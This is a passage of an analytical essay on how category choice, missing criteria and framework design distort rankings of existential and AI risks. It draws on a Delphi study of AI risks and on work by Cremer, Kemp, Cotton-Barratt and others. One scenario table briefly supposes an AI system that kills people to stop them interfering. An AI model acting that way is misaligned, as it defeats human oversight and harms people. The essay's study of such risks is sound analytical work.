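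Asking for ranges instead of single figures is a more obvious remedy, but it doesn't work well. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes two studies in which people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities. Their answers still depended on the partition, even though they could have used the ranges to express ignorance instead of dividing the probability equally among the categories. An error bar around an estimate can therefore shift with the estimate when the categories change.

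### Splitting criteria and budgets

The same thing happens to criteria. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes in a "value tree", which breaks a decision into objectives and the objectives into measurable attributes. Every tree had the same number of objectives, three, but divided them into three to six attributes. People gave significantly more total weight to the objectives that the tree described in more detail. This held for several ways of eliciting weights, although methods that inferred weights from people's judgments of whole options were somewhat less affected.

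A committee that gives every criterion equal weight shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose it scores two areas from 0 to 100.

| | Severity | Ease of progress | Lack of existing funding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 56.7 |
| Area B | 50 | 65 | 65 | 60 |

B wins. Then someone suggests replacing severity with two criteria, "immediate deaths" and "lasting damage". If each area gets its old severity score on both criteria, A now averages 62.5 and B 57.5. The committee has learned nothing about either area, but severity now carries half the weight instead of a third.

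The strict ITN formula is safer here because it has no weights to inflate. An analyst can divide importance into immediate deaths and lasting damage, estimate each in the same unit and add them up. The total should equal her original estimate, but in practice it may be higher, as support theory predicts. She can at least see the discrepancy and ask which figure she believes.

The way options are grouped also affects how people divide money among beneficiaries, as Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. A funder who divides her money evenly between AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk gives AI a third. If she lists technical AI safety, AI governance and AI security separately, an even split gives AI three fifths. An even split across the 17 proposals that Farquhar and colleagues shortlisted would have given pandemic planning,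 pathogen liability insurance and the surveillance prize 18% of the money between them. The right split depends on how fast returns diminish in each field, which is unaffected by how many entries the field has on the list.

Splitting can affect choices even when nobody has to estimate anything. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) gave 400 people choices between two gambles for real money. A table showed the exact probability and payoff of each possible outcome. When the researchers split the column in which the safer gamble paid more into two, without changing the total probability or the payoffs, the share of people choosing that gamble rose by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added another 6 to 7 points, and further splits added little. Moving part of the split column to the far right of the table reduced the effect by roughly 9 points.

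Choosing a gamble is very different from ranking threats to humanity, so the 19.5-point figure shouldn't be applied to these rankings. The diminishing effect of further splits is more useful, and the equal-split formula shows it too. If the expert's 40% risk fills one of three categories, its judged share is 38%. The share rises to 43% if the risk fills two of four categories, and to 46% if it fills three of five. A list that splits one risk into two entries and gives every other risk one may therefore already have most of the distortion that further splitting would produce.

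### Would existential-risk specialists do better?

Hardly anyone has directly tested how the choice of categories changes judgements about existential risks. The obvious experiment would give specialists the same risks divided into different categories and compare their answers. The evidence so far comes from studies of judgements about cars, hotels, weather and lost hikers, so applying it to existential risks requires some care.

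Knowledge does seem to help. Fox and Clemen found less partition dependence among people who knew more about the subject, and Fox and colleagues found less in allocations by people with relevant experience. The mechanics moved a larger part of the missing share than the students did. Specialists on existential risk also know the standard list so well that they would notice at once if a tree left out something as large as nuclear war.

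But the mechanics had seen many cars that wouldn't start and had found out what was wrong with most of them, while a specialist on existential risk has never seen one of the outcomes in question. Most specialists also know only one field well, so a virologist comparing pandemics with AI may know little more about AI than a student does. Training in probability is not enough protection either, since Fox and Clemen's paper includes a study in which top experts in decision analysis showed the same bias.

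Specialists are probably better at noticing a missing risk than a missing branch within one. They would notice if "AI" had disappeared from a list of risks, but might not notice if a tree for AI covered takeover by a misaligned system and misuse by terrorists and left out a gradual loss of human control. If they missed it, they would score AI too low. The experiments also removed only causes that the participants already knew, so they can't show how people would allow for a danger that nobody has thought of. Still, people who undercount ignition faults seem unlikely to do better with unknown dangers.

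The pull towards equal shares is strongest when experts divide a fixed total, such as 100% of existential risk or a budget. It is weaker when they rate each area separately from 1 to 5, because adding an area doesn't force the other ratings down. Even then, availability can make a vaguely described area look less serious than one with a detailed list of scenarios.

Researchers could test the effect of the categories directly, at little expense. They could randomly give half of a group of specialists a list in which AI is one of three categories, and the other half a list in which it fills three of five, then ask everyone for AI's share of total risk. In the worked example, the answers are 38% and 46%, a difference of 8 points. If individual answers typically vary by about 20 points, the test would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that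 size. That is a lot of specialists for a small field, so it might be easier to ask the same people twice, some months apart, with the categories changed.

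## What happens when a criterion is missing

A committee that splits one criterion into two distorts its weights, but it still scores the candidates on everything it has thought of. If nobody thinks of a criterion, no candidate gets a score on it. When researchers tested whether people know what they want from an important decision, the participants left out about half of what mattered to them.

### Forgetting half the list

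In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well, then showed them a master list of about 30 objectives. The students ticked the relevant ones and matched these to their own lists. Any ticked objective without a match was something the student cared about but hadn't thought of.

In the first two studies, students imagined choosing an MBA programme, a choice they had all made recently. In the third, students were choosing a real summer internship and had a week to think about it, with a reminder partway through.

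| | MBA choice, full-time students | MBA choice, executives | Internship choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missing from it | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Many of the missing objectives were important to the people who had missed them. Among the full-time students, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 10% had missed the most important one. Among the executives, who ranked theirs a week later and so were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, the figures were 79% and 35%. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had missed. They gave only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective that the researchers had added,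 so they weren't simply rating everything highly.

Bond and colleagues think people picture a decision too narrowly, which brings only some of their objectives to mind. Laziness doesn't explain the result well. If it did, the students with the shortest lists should have missed the most objectives, but in the first study they didn't.

One of the researchers, Ralph Keeney, had seen something similar at the disc-drive maker Seagate, which was building a software company out of about a dozen firms it had bought. In 1995 he began working with Seagate on objectives for the new company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and sent them written lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it described what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of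 them, or 36%. Only one person had mentioned being a good corporate citizen, so the list would have lacked that objective without that interview. The true share may be a little higher than 36%, since it is easy to agree with a finished list in a meeting.

These findings show that a short list of criteria is weak evidence that nothing else matters to the people who wrote it. They don't prove that longer lists lead to better decisions, as the researchers acknowledge. In the internship study, more time to think didn't solve the problem of missing objectives. A follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), found that people listed more objectives when they saw the names of categories, or when someone warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better.

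### Good criteria matter more than exact weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects evidence that weights, which committees often spend much of their time arguing about, matter less than people expect. It compares several ways of predicting an outcome from the same information, such as students' grades from test scores and personality ratings. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

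| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The researchers randomized only the size of the weights and made sure that each variable counted in the right direction. The random weights did at least as well as the human judges, and equal weights beat fitted ones in two of the three cases. Dawes sums up the task as "to know what variables to look at and then know how to add". He reports that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per variable to beat equal weights. Analysts ranking existential risks have no observed catastrophes to fit weights to, so they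 lose little by starting with equal ones.

A simple model shows why omitting criteria is worse than weighting them badly. Suppose ten unrelated criteria matter equally, and candidates' scores on each follow a bell curve. A group that uses all ten but gives half of them double weight will still rank two randomly chosen candidates correctly about 90% of the time. A group that weights five criteria correctly and omits the other five will do so only 75% of the time. The omission matters much less if scores on the criteria tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, five criteria give the right order about 91% of the time.

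Weights matter when criteria are negatively correlated. Suppose one analyst gives the first of two criteria double weight and a colleague gives the second double weight. Their totals have a correlation of 0.80 if the criteria are uncorrelated, 0.5 if the criteria have a correlation of −0.5, and zero if the criteria have a correlation of −0.8. Importance and neglectedness are probably negatively correlated, because large problems tend to attract money. An existential-risk funder should therefore be slower than a university admissions office to conclude that any sensible weights will do.

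Dawes's best example of finding the right criteria is a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a hollow-point bullet because the standard one often failed to stop people from shooting back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the new bullet would cause far worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets, as if a more effective bullet had to be more harmful. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and got three criteria: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to score the bullets on each.

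Stopping power depended mostly on the width of the wound, while the risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders depended mostly on how deeply the bullet penetrated. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three criteria equally and found a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or endanger bystanders. The city council accepted it. The equal weights were less neutral than they look, because injury and danger to bystanders were almost the same criterion and together got two-thirds of the weight. But separating stopping power from injury did far more to settle the dispute than adjusting the weights could have.

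Dawes trusted experts to know what to look for. That seems inconsistent with the MBA students' lists, which left out about half of what belonged on them. His studies show that experts chose useful variables, but not that they chose all of the useful ones. Even the best predictions in the table leave most of the variation unexplained. Dawes attributes much of that to chance, and he may be right, but missing variables would have the same effect.

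### When the order reverses

Whether a missing criterion changes the order of two candidates depends on three numbers. Let *d* be A's lead over B on the existing criteria, *g* be B's lead over A on the missing one, and *w* be the weight that the missing criterion deserves. Adding it shrinks A's lead to (1 − *w*)*d* and gives B an advantage of *wg*. B overtakes A when

*w* > *d* / (*d* + *g*)

Suppose A leads B by 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and B scores 4 points higher on the missing criterion. The order reverses if that criterion deserves more than 0.5/4.5, or about 11%, of the total weight. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

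| A's lead on the existing criteria | B better by 1 point on the missing one | B better by 2 points | B better by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The 11% case is extreme, because four points is the largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5. But 11% is not much weight. If a committee adds a sixth criterion to five equally weighted ones and keeps the weights equal, the new criterion gets 17%.

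Several criteria may be missing at once. If the internship students had used their importance ratings as weights, the objectives they missed would have made up about 52% of the total weight. The order then reverses whenever B's average lead on the missing objectives is about as large as A's average lead on the listed ones. B's average lead on the missing objectives is usually modest, because A will do better on some of them.

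When the factors are multiplied, as in the ITN framework, no weight limits how much a missing factor can change the result. Suppose area A scores three times as high as area B, but nobody has asked whether the work can be staffed. If a funder has an 80% chance of finding someone able to run the project in B and an 8% chance in A, B is about 3.3 times as good as A once staffing is counted.

### Ranking 24 AI risks

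Real rankings can have margins much smaller than half a point. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

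The 24 categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains.

| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
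| Malicious actors | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

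For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

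These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

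The first and fifth risks are only 0.05 points apart. By the reversal rule, if false information scored one point higher than dangerous capabilities on a missing criterion, that criterion would need less than 5% of the weight to change their order. A gap this small could also be due to who happened to answer, because the panels differed, with between 68 and 120 experts claiming knowledge of each of these risks.

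The average hides larger differences in the chance of catastrophe because it treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk certain to be "substantial" (1 to 99 deaths, for physical harm) scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of being negligible or killing over a million people. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, a public page for exploring the results, sorts the risks by catastrophic ratings by default, which puts competitive dynamics fourth among these five instead of tied for first.

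The scale is even coarser for existential risk, because level 5 includes both a million deaths and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. A funder concerned with extinction therefore can't assume that the chance of an existential catastrophe is anywhere near 21.5%.

### How the order changes

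In the mitigation scenario, average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophic harm fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, to 11% for power centralisation, and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10%, including two that were not in the original top five, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

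This change of order deserves some caution because only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, the fewest for any category. The description of the mitigations was also brief, so experts may have had very different policies in mind.

In a separate question, all 272 experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but only 20th by severity.

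Part of this gap may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only in fields they knew but could choose their top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest this, and also that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale didn't capture. The repository's definition of overreliance supports the second explanation, because it includes emotional dependence, loss of autonomy and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten kinds of harm fits these well. If so, the experts noticed a missing criterion but could express it only when choosing their top concerns, where they didn't have to use the scale.

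### Harm to AI systems, and tractability

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge two omissions that affect how people should use the ranking. The first concerns AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. None of the ten kinds of harm could happen to an AI system. The survey instructions were to adapt the column for human and civil rights, but experts' comments showed that many found this difficult. Some rated harm to AI systems, while others rated the harm people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems are sentient.

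One expert thought the risk to AI welfare was more than 99.999% likely to amount to nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, the result might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. That view scores 1.00 on a five-point scale, the lowest possible score, because no harm can be rated above 5, however bad it is. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main figures, put the ratings in the supplementary material, and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

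The other omission, which matters more for most funders, is that the study didn't assess how tractable each risk was, what reducing it would cost, or which measures would work. It therefore ranks the risks by danger, which corresponds roughly to importance in the ITN framework, and can't show where more money would do the most good. Differences in tractability could easily outweigh a gap of 0.05 points in severity.

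Comparing the two scenarios doesn't establish how tractable each risk is. Competitive dynamics had one of the largest falls in catastrophic risk, about 10 percentage points, so it would rank near the top by how much mitigation achieves but low by how much risk remains afterwards. The researchers can't say whether the largest falls reflect tractable problems, work already under way, or high starting estimates that had further to fall. Nobody estimated what the imagined mitigations would cost.

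### What a funder can still use

Three risks score high on every measure in the study: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation. All three are in the top five by severity and among the top concerns, and they stay above 10% after mitigation. The first two overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under either. It would be reasonable to study these three first, without giving weight to their order.

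The levels are less reliable than the grouping. The experts specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The order stays the same if all the estimates are too high by a similar factor, but not if specialists in some fields exaggerate more than those in others. The study can't rule this out because each risk had its own panel.

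The study also asked who should act, and the answers were clearer. For nearly every risk, experts gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable. Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. Experts agreed on 81% of the combinations of risk and group that they rated "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable".

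A funder could use this to decide whose behaviour a project should try to change, but would still need estimates of tractability and existing spending to choose between projects. Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study to rate possible mitigations on effectiveness and tractability. That study could start with the three risks that lead on every measure, though a cheap way to reduce the risk ranked 20th might do more good.

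## What broad frameworks for existential risk are said to leave out

The experts in the Delphi study rated each of 24 AI risks separately. General works on existential risk usually also list separate hazards, though fewer of them, and give each a probability. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp mostly accept the hazards listed, but object that this format leaves out other important factors, such as weaknesses that make many disasters worse, or harm done by precautions.

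### The hazard list and its merits

A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong lists 12 risks to civilisation. Its probabilities range from 0.00003% to 5%, as Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) note in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. The largest is over 160,000 times the smallest, so even if every figure were wrong by a factor of ten, a reader could still tell which end of the range deserves more attention.

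A list also makes it easy to divide the work. A volcanologist can estimate the chance of a huge eruption without an opinion about AI, and a critic can dispute her figure without rejecting the others. The record of natural hazards is long enough to support fairly good estimates. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of 0–0.05% per century for extinction from natural causes, compared with estimates of one in six or more for an existential catastrophe of any kind. The figures measure slightly different outcomes, but the gap is a strong reason to spend more on human-made dangers than on asteroids.

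The figures for human-made hazards are much weaker. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation would likely do enough damage to strongly justify prevention, but that it is unclear how plausible extinction from any of them is. Cremer and Kemp think this uncertainty unfairly favours speculative hazards. Researchers can tell a seemingly complete story in which AI kills everyone, and nobody can yet rule it out, whereas data limit what they can claim about climate change. Imagination probably plays a large part in these rankings. But having good data about a hazard doesn't make it more dangerous, and a funder who backed only well-measured risks would spend far too much on asteroids.

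### Weaknesses that many hazards share

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that researchers concentrate on spectacular events and neglect the condition of the society that the events strike. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. For example, an earthquake is a serious risk only where people have built in an earthquake zone and their buildings can collapse.

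Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come from human biology, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has deployed a defence, as with asteroids. People create others by relying on a few staple crops and on computer chips with the same security flaws. Some are deliberate, such as nuclear forces that stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false. The origin matters to a funder because law and policy can do little about human biology but a good deal about launch procedures.

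An invented example shows how this could change priorities. Suppose a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and a crop disease each have a 5% chance this century of ruining harvests worldwide, and one in ten of these harvest failures leads to a permanent collapse of civilization. The combined risk of permanent collapse is about 1.5%. Eliminating one of the three hazards would cut it by about 0.5 percentage points. Better emergency food supplies that halved the chance of collapse after a failed harvest would cut it by about 0.75 points. A list of hazards has no entry for food supplies, and an analyst who counted them only as protection against eruptions would miss two-thirds of their benefit.

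*No Place to Hide?* applies this approach to places, comparing their resilience to seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. No place is resilient to all seven. Australia does well against the widest range of them, though it would still need trade and international cooperation. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good governance and decentralisation each help against several catastrophes, but they can conflict. For example, an island that closes its borders to keep out a disease can then run short of imported fuel for its farms.

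A list of hazards can account for vulnerability, since the chance that an eruption leads to extinction already includes the chance that the survivors starve. But an analyst who sees only one number per hazard will tend to look for ways to stop the hazard. That is the right approach for a few hazards. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability hardly matters for something as extreme as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. They also acknowledge that their extra categories make it harder to frame a response, and they put no numbers into the formula, so analysts can't yet use it to judge whether food supplies should come before pandemic prevention.

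### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the strength of society's defences into the calculation itself. People can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough to survive and recover afterwards. Let *c* be the chance that a hazard gets past prevention, *g* the chance that the resulting catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The chance of extinction is

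*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If *c* is 20%, *g* is 10% and *e* is 5%, then *p* is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three cuts *p* to 0.05%. But taking 4 percentage points off *c* reduces *p* by a fifth, while taking 4 points off *e* reduces it by four fifths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times each chance could be halved.

If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, and a chance close to 100% is usually hard to halve. The recommendation is therefore to work on deflection and food supplies instead of on response, the layer between them. For most other hazards, the recommendation is to strengthen all three layers, provided the budget is large enough.

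The best way to divide money among the layers depends on the budget. Suppose the first halving costs $10 million for prevention, $20 million for response and $40 million for resilience, and each further halving of the same layer costs twice as much as the last. A donor should then spend the first $50 million on prevention and response, and none of it on resilience. With $170 million, she could halve *c* (prevention) three times, *g* (response) twice and *e* (resilience) once, which would cut the risk to a sixty-fourth of its original level.

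The paper also classifies dangers by how they get past each layer.

| Scenario | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | It spreads in many steps | People carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid causes a long winter | Nature | The damage is global at once | The environment can't support people |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by a nuclear winter | Accident | A few people can trigger enormous damage | The environment can't support people |
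| A proxy war becomes a nuclear war, and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | A few people can trigger enormous damage | Survivors lack abilities they need to withstand a later disaster |
| An AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering | Unforeseen effect of new technology | One large jump in capability | The system sets out to reach everyone |

Two of these scenarios would both be listed as "nuclear war" on a hazard list. Better early-warning systems would help with the false alarm but do little about the proxy war. Emergency food would matter most after a nuclear winter, and preserved technical knowledge if survivors had to rebuild. An analyst who scored nuclear war as a whole could easily miss one of these projects.

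The method doesn't show how to divide money between different hazards. It covers only extinction, so it excludes a permanent dictatorship with billions of survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between the layers. For instance, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment.

The layers may also fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that the major powers cooperate well this century, and that each layer fails 10% of the time if they do and 50% of the time if they don't. Each layer then fails 30% of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives a 2.7% chance of extinction. The true chance is 6.3%, the average of 0.1% with cooperation and 12.5% without it. The formula is still correct, but analysts have to estimate *g* and *e* for worlds where the earlier layers have already failed.

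### When risks overlap or set each other off

The probabilities on a list of hazards can't simply be added together. If humanity faces two independent existential risks this century, A at 10% and B at 20%, the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Eliminating A lowers the total risk by 8 points, to 20%, and eliminating B lowers it by 18 points, to 10%. Each reduction is 2 points smaller than the listed risk because there is a 2% chance that both would occur, in which case eliminating one would still leave the other.

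The risks may not be independent, and this can change the savings much more.

| How A and B are related | Total risk | Points saved by eliminating A | Points saved by eliminating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| Independent | 28% | 8 | 18 |
| A occurs only when B would too | 20% | 0 | 10 |

A hazard list would show the same 10% and 20% in every case. In the last row, work on A achieves nothing unless somebody also deals with B. These adjustments are small when all the risks are small, and they grow as the total risk rises. For independent risks of 10% and 90%, eliminating the larger lowers the total risk by 81 percentage points, while eliminating the smaller lowers it by one.

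One disaster can also disable the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to this one, and the congestion stopped them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

Cremer and Kemp see a similar danger in stratospheric aerosol injection, the spraying of particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It wouldn't appear on most hazard lists. But if a war or solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had been masking would arrive quickly. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and a 2018 study by Andy Parker and Peter Irvine rated the risk as low.

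A "risk factor" is anything that weakens defences against many hazards, whether or not it could cause extinction itself. Suppose there are five independent hazards, each with a 2% chance of causing extinction, for a combined risk of 9.6%. Suppose also that a war between major powers would raise each chance to 3%, and the combined risk to 14.1%. If the chance of such a war is 40%, preventing it would lower the combined risk by 1.8 percentage points. That is almost as much as the reduction of about 2.2 points from eliminating one of the five hazards, even though the war could not kill everyone by itself.

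Cremer and Kemp complain that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* discusses risk factors but still gives priority to direct risks. That priority may be a mistake, but the size of a risk factor alone doesn't show that it is. Preventing war between major powers, for example, is very difficult, and governments already devote enormous resources to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether the next dollar would do the most good against single risks, groups of risks or underlying factors.

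### Harm without a single disaster

Liu and colleagues describe "boring apocalypses", which are slow collapses that result from many ordinary pressures. The historical evidence they cite is mixed. Jared Diamond describes civilisations that declined over long periods through complex interactions, but Niall Ferguson thinks a civilisation can seem stable for a long time and then collapse after a slight disturbance.

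Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of slow harm to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. These needs give institutions a reason to serve human interests, but that reason weakens as AI systems take over more of the work. The effects can also reinforce each other. Companies that need few workers could use their wealth to lobby against protections for people, and a government that got most of its revenue from those companies would have less reason to refuse. People could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system disobeying orders or seizing power.

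If this is right, some popular work on AI safety could speed up gradual disempowerment. Research that makes each system obey its owner would reduce the risk of a takeover, but it would also make AI a more attractive replacement for workers. A funder worried about this would spend more on political institutions, the ownership of AI, and ways to measure how much influence people still have.

The process may not go that far. People keep their votes and property when they retire, and slow changes give people time to notice and object. But retired people live in societies that still need workers, so their position may not show what would happen if almost nobody's labour mattered. People are also often bad at dealing with problems that take generations to develop, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note about global warming.

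The Delphi study's hazard list included slow processes, but ratings that stop at 2030 are a poor measure of a process whose worst effects might come decades later.

### How good the future would be

Preventing extinction doesn't guarantee that the future will be good. In their *Better Futures* essays (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people concerned with the long term should pay more attention to how well things go if humanity survives. Even a rich and peaceful civilisation might make a lasting moral mistake, for instance in how it treated digital minds, and lose most of the value it could have achieved.

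Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 20% of the value open to it. The expected value is then 16% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 20%, a gain of 4 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the chance of survival unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 64 points and sixteen times as large.

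The broad definition of existential risk covers permanently terrible futures, but the quality of a future can also change by degrees. In the example, raising the quality of surviving futures from 20% to 25% would do as much good as eliminating all the remaining risk of extinction, without preventing any single catastrophe. Improving quality also helps if the future would otherwise be bad, whereas making a bad future last longer does harm.

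The argument is much weaker if survivors would eventually agree on good values anyway, or if almost any lasting civilisation would come close to the best achievable. It also addresses importance much more than tractability. In the example, work on quality is the better choice only if a dollar spent on it closes at least a sixteenth as large a share of the quality gap as a dollar spent on survival closes of the survival gap. Nobody has shown which actions today would improve a society centuries from now, so work on quality may not meet even this seemingly low threshold.

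### Whose values, and what the precautions might do

Any score for the quality of the future depends on someone's idea of a good life. Cremer and Kemp argue that existential risk also depends on such an idea, though this is harder to notice. They associate the field's best-known definitions with a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three views: people should use technology to go beyond human limits, the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and effects on the far future should determine at least some choices. They think few people would accept all three, and cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes the second view.

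Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that a small group's values affect which dangers count and which policies seem acceptable. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take time to decide what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell which risks to remove until they have some idea of which futures are worth protecting.

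Some critics of these frameworks recommend separating the science of what could cause extinction or mass death from the ethics of which futures are good. A funder could do this by keeping one list for extinction, which most moral views oppose, and another for outcomes such as a permanent halt to technological progress, stating the values that make each of those outcomes seem bad.

Values also affect how people judge precautions. Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of extinction could justify extreme emergency powers. Forty-five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution. Cremer and Kemp have the same worry about Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument, in which worldwide surveillance and policing would protect humanity from dangerous technology.

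Suppose such a system would cut the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics from 3% to 1%, but add a 3% chance of permanent world dictatorship. Someone who thinks the dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction would count that 3% as equivalent to a 1.5% risk of extinction, and so see a net benefit of half a percentage point. If they thought the two were equally bad, they would see a net loss of one point. A score for pandemic risk alone would include only the two-point reduction.

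Cremer and Kemp also ask why, if most existential risk comes from new technology, the works they examined so rarely consider stopping its development. They point to a 1976 treaty against hostile uses of weather modification. The treaty followed a US attempt to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and it seems to have curtailed research. It is a useful counterexample to the claim that nobody can restrain technology, but it is weak evidence that governments could stop AI development, because weather weapons were never expected to be nearly as profitable as AI.

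Delay can cause harm too, for instance by postponing a vaccine technology that would have stopped a pandemic. Cremer and Kemp say they will not compare the techno-utopian approach with alternatives, so their paper doesn't show that another approach would be safer. They want a wider range of people to judge proposed policies, which could bring more values into the choice but wouldn't by itself produce a ranking.

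### What researchers write about

The well-known books that Cremer and Kemp criticise are a small part of the literature. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, including Kemp, reviewed the whole field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). They found 3,437 documents that used the term "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", grouped them by how many references they shared, and removed irrelevant ones, which left ten clusters of research.

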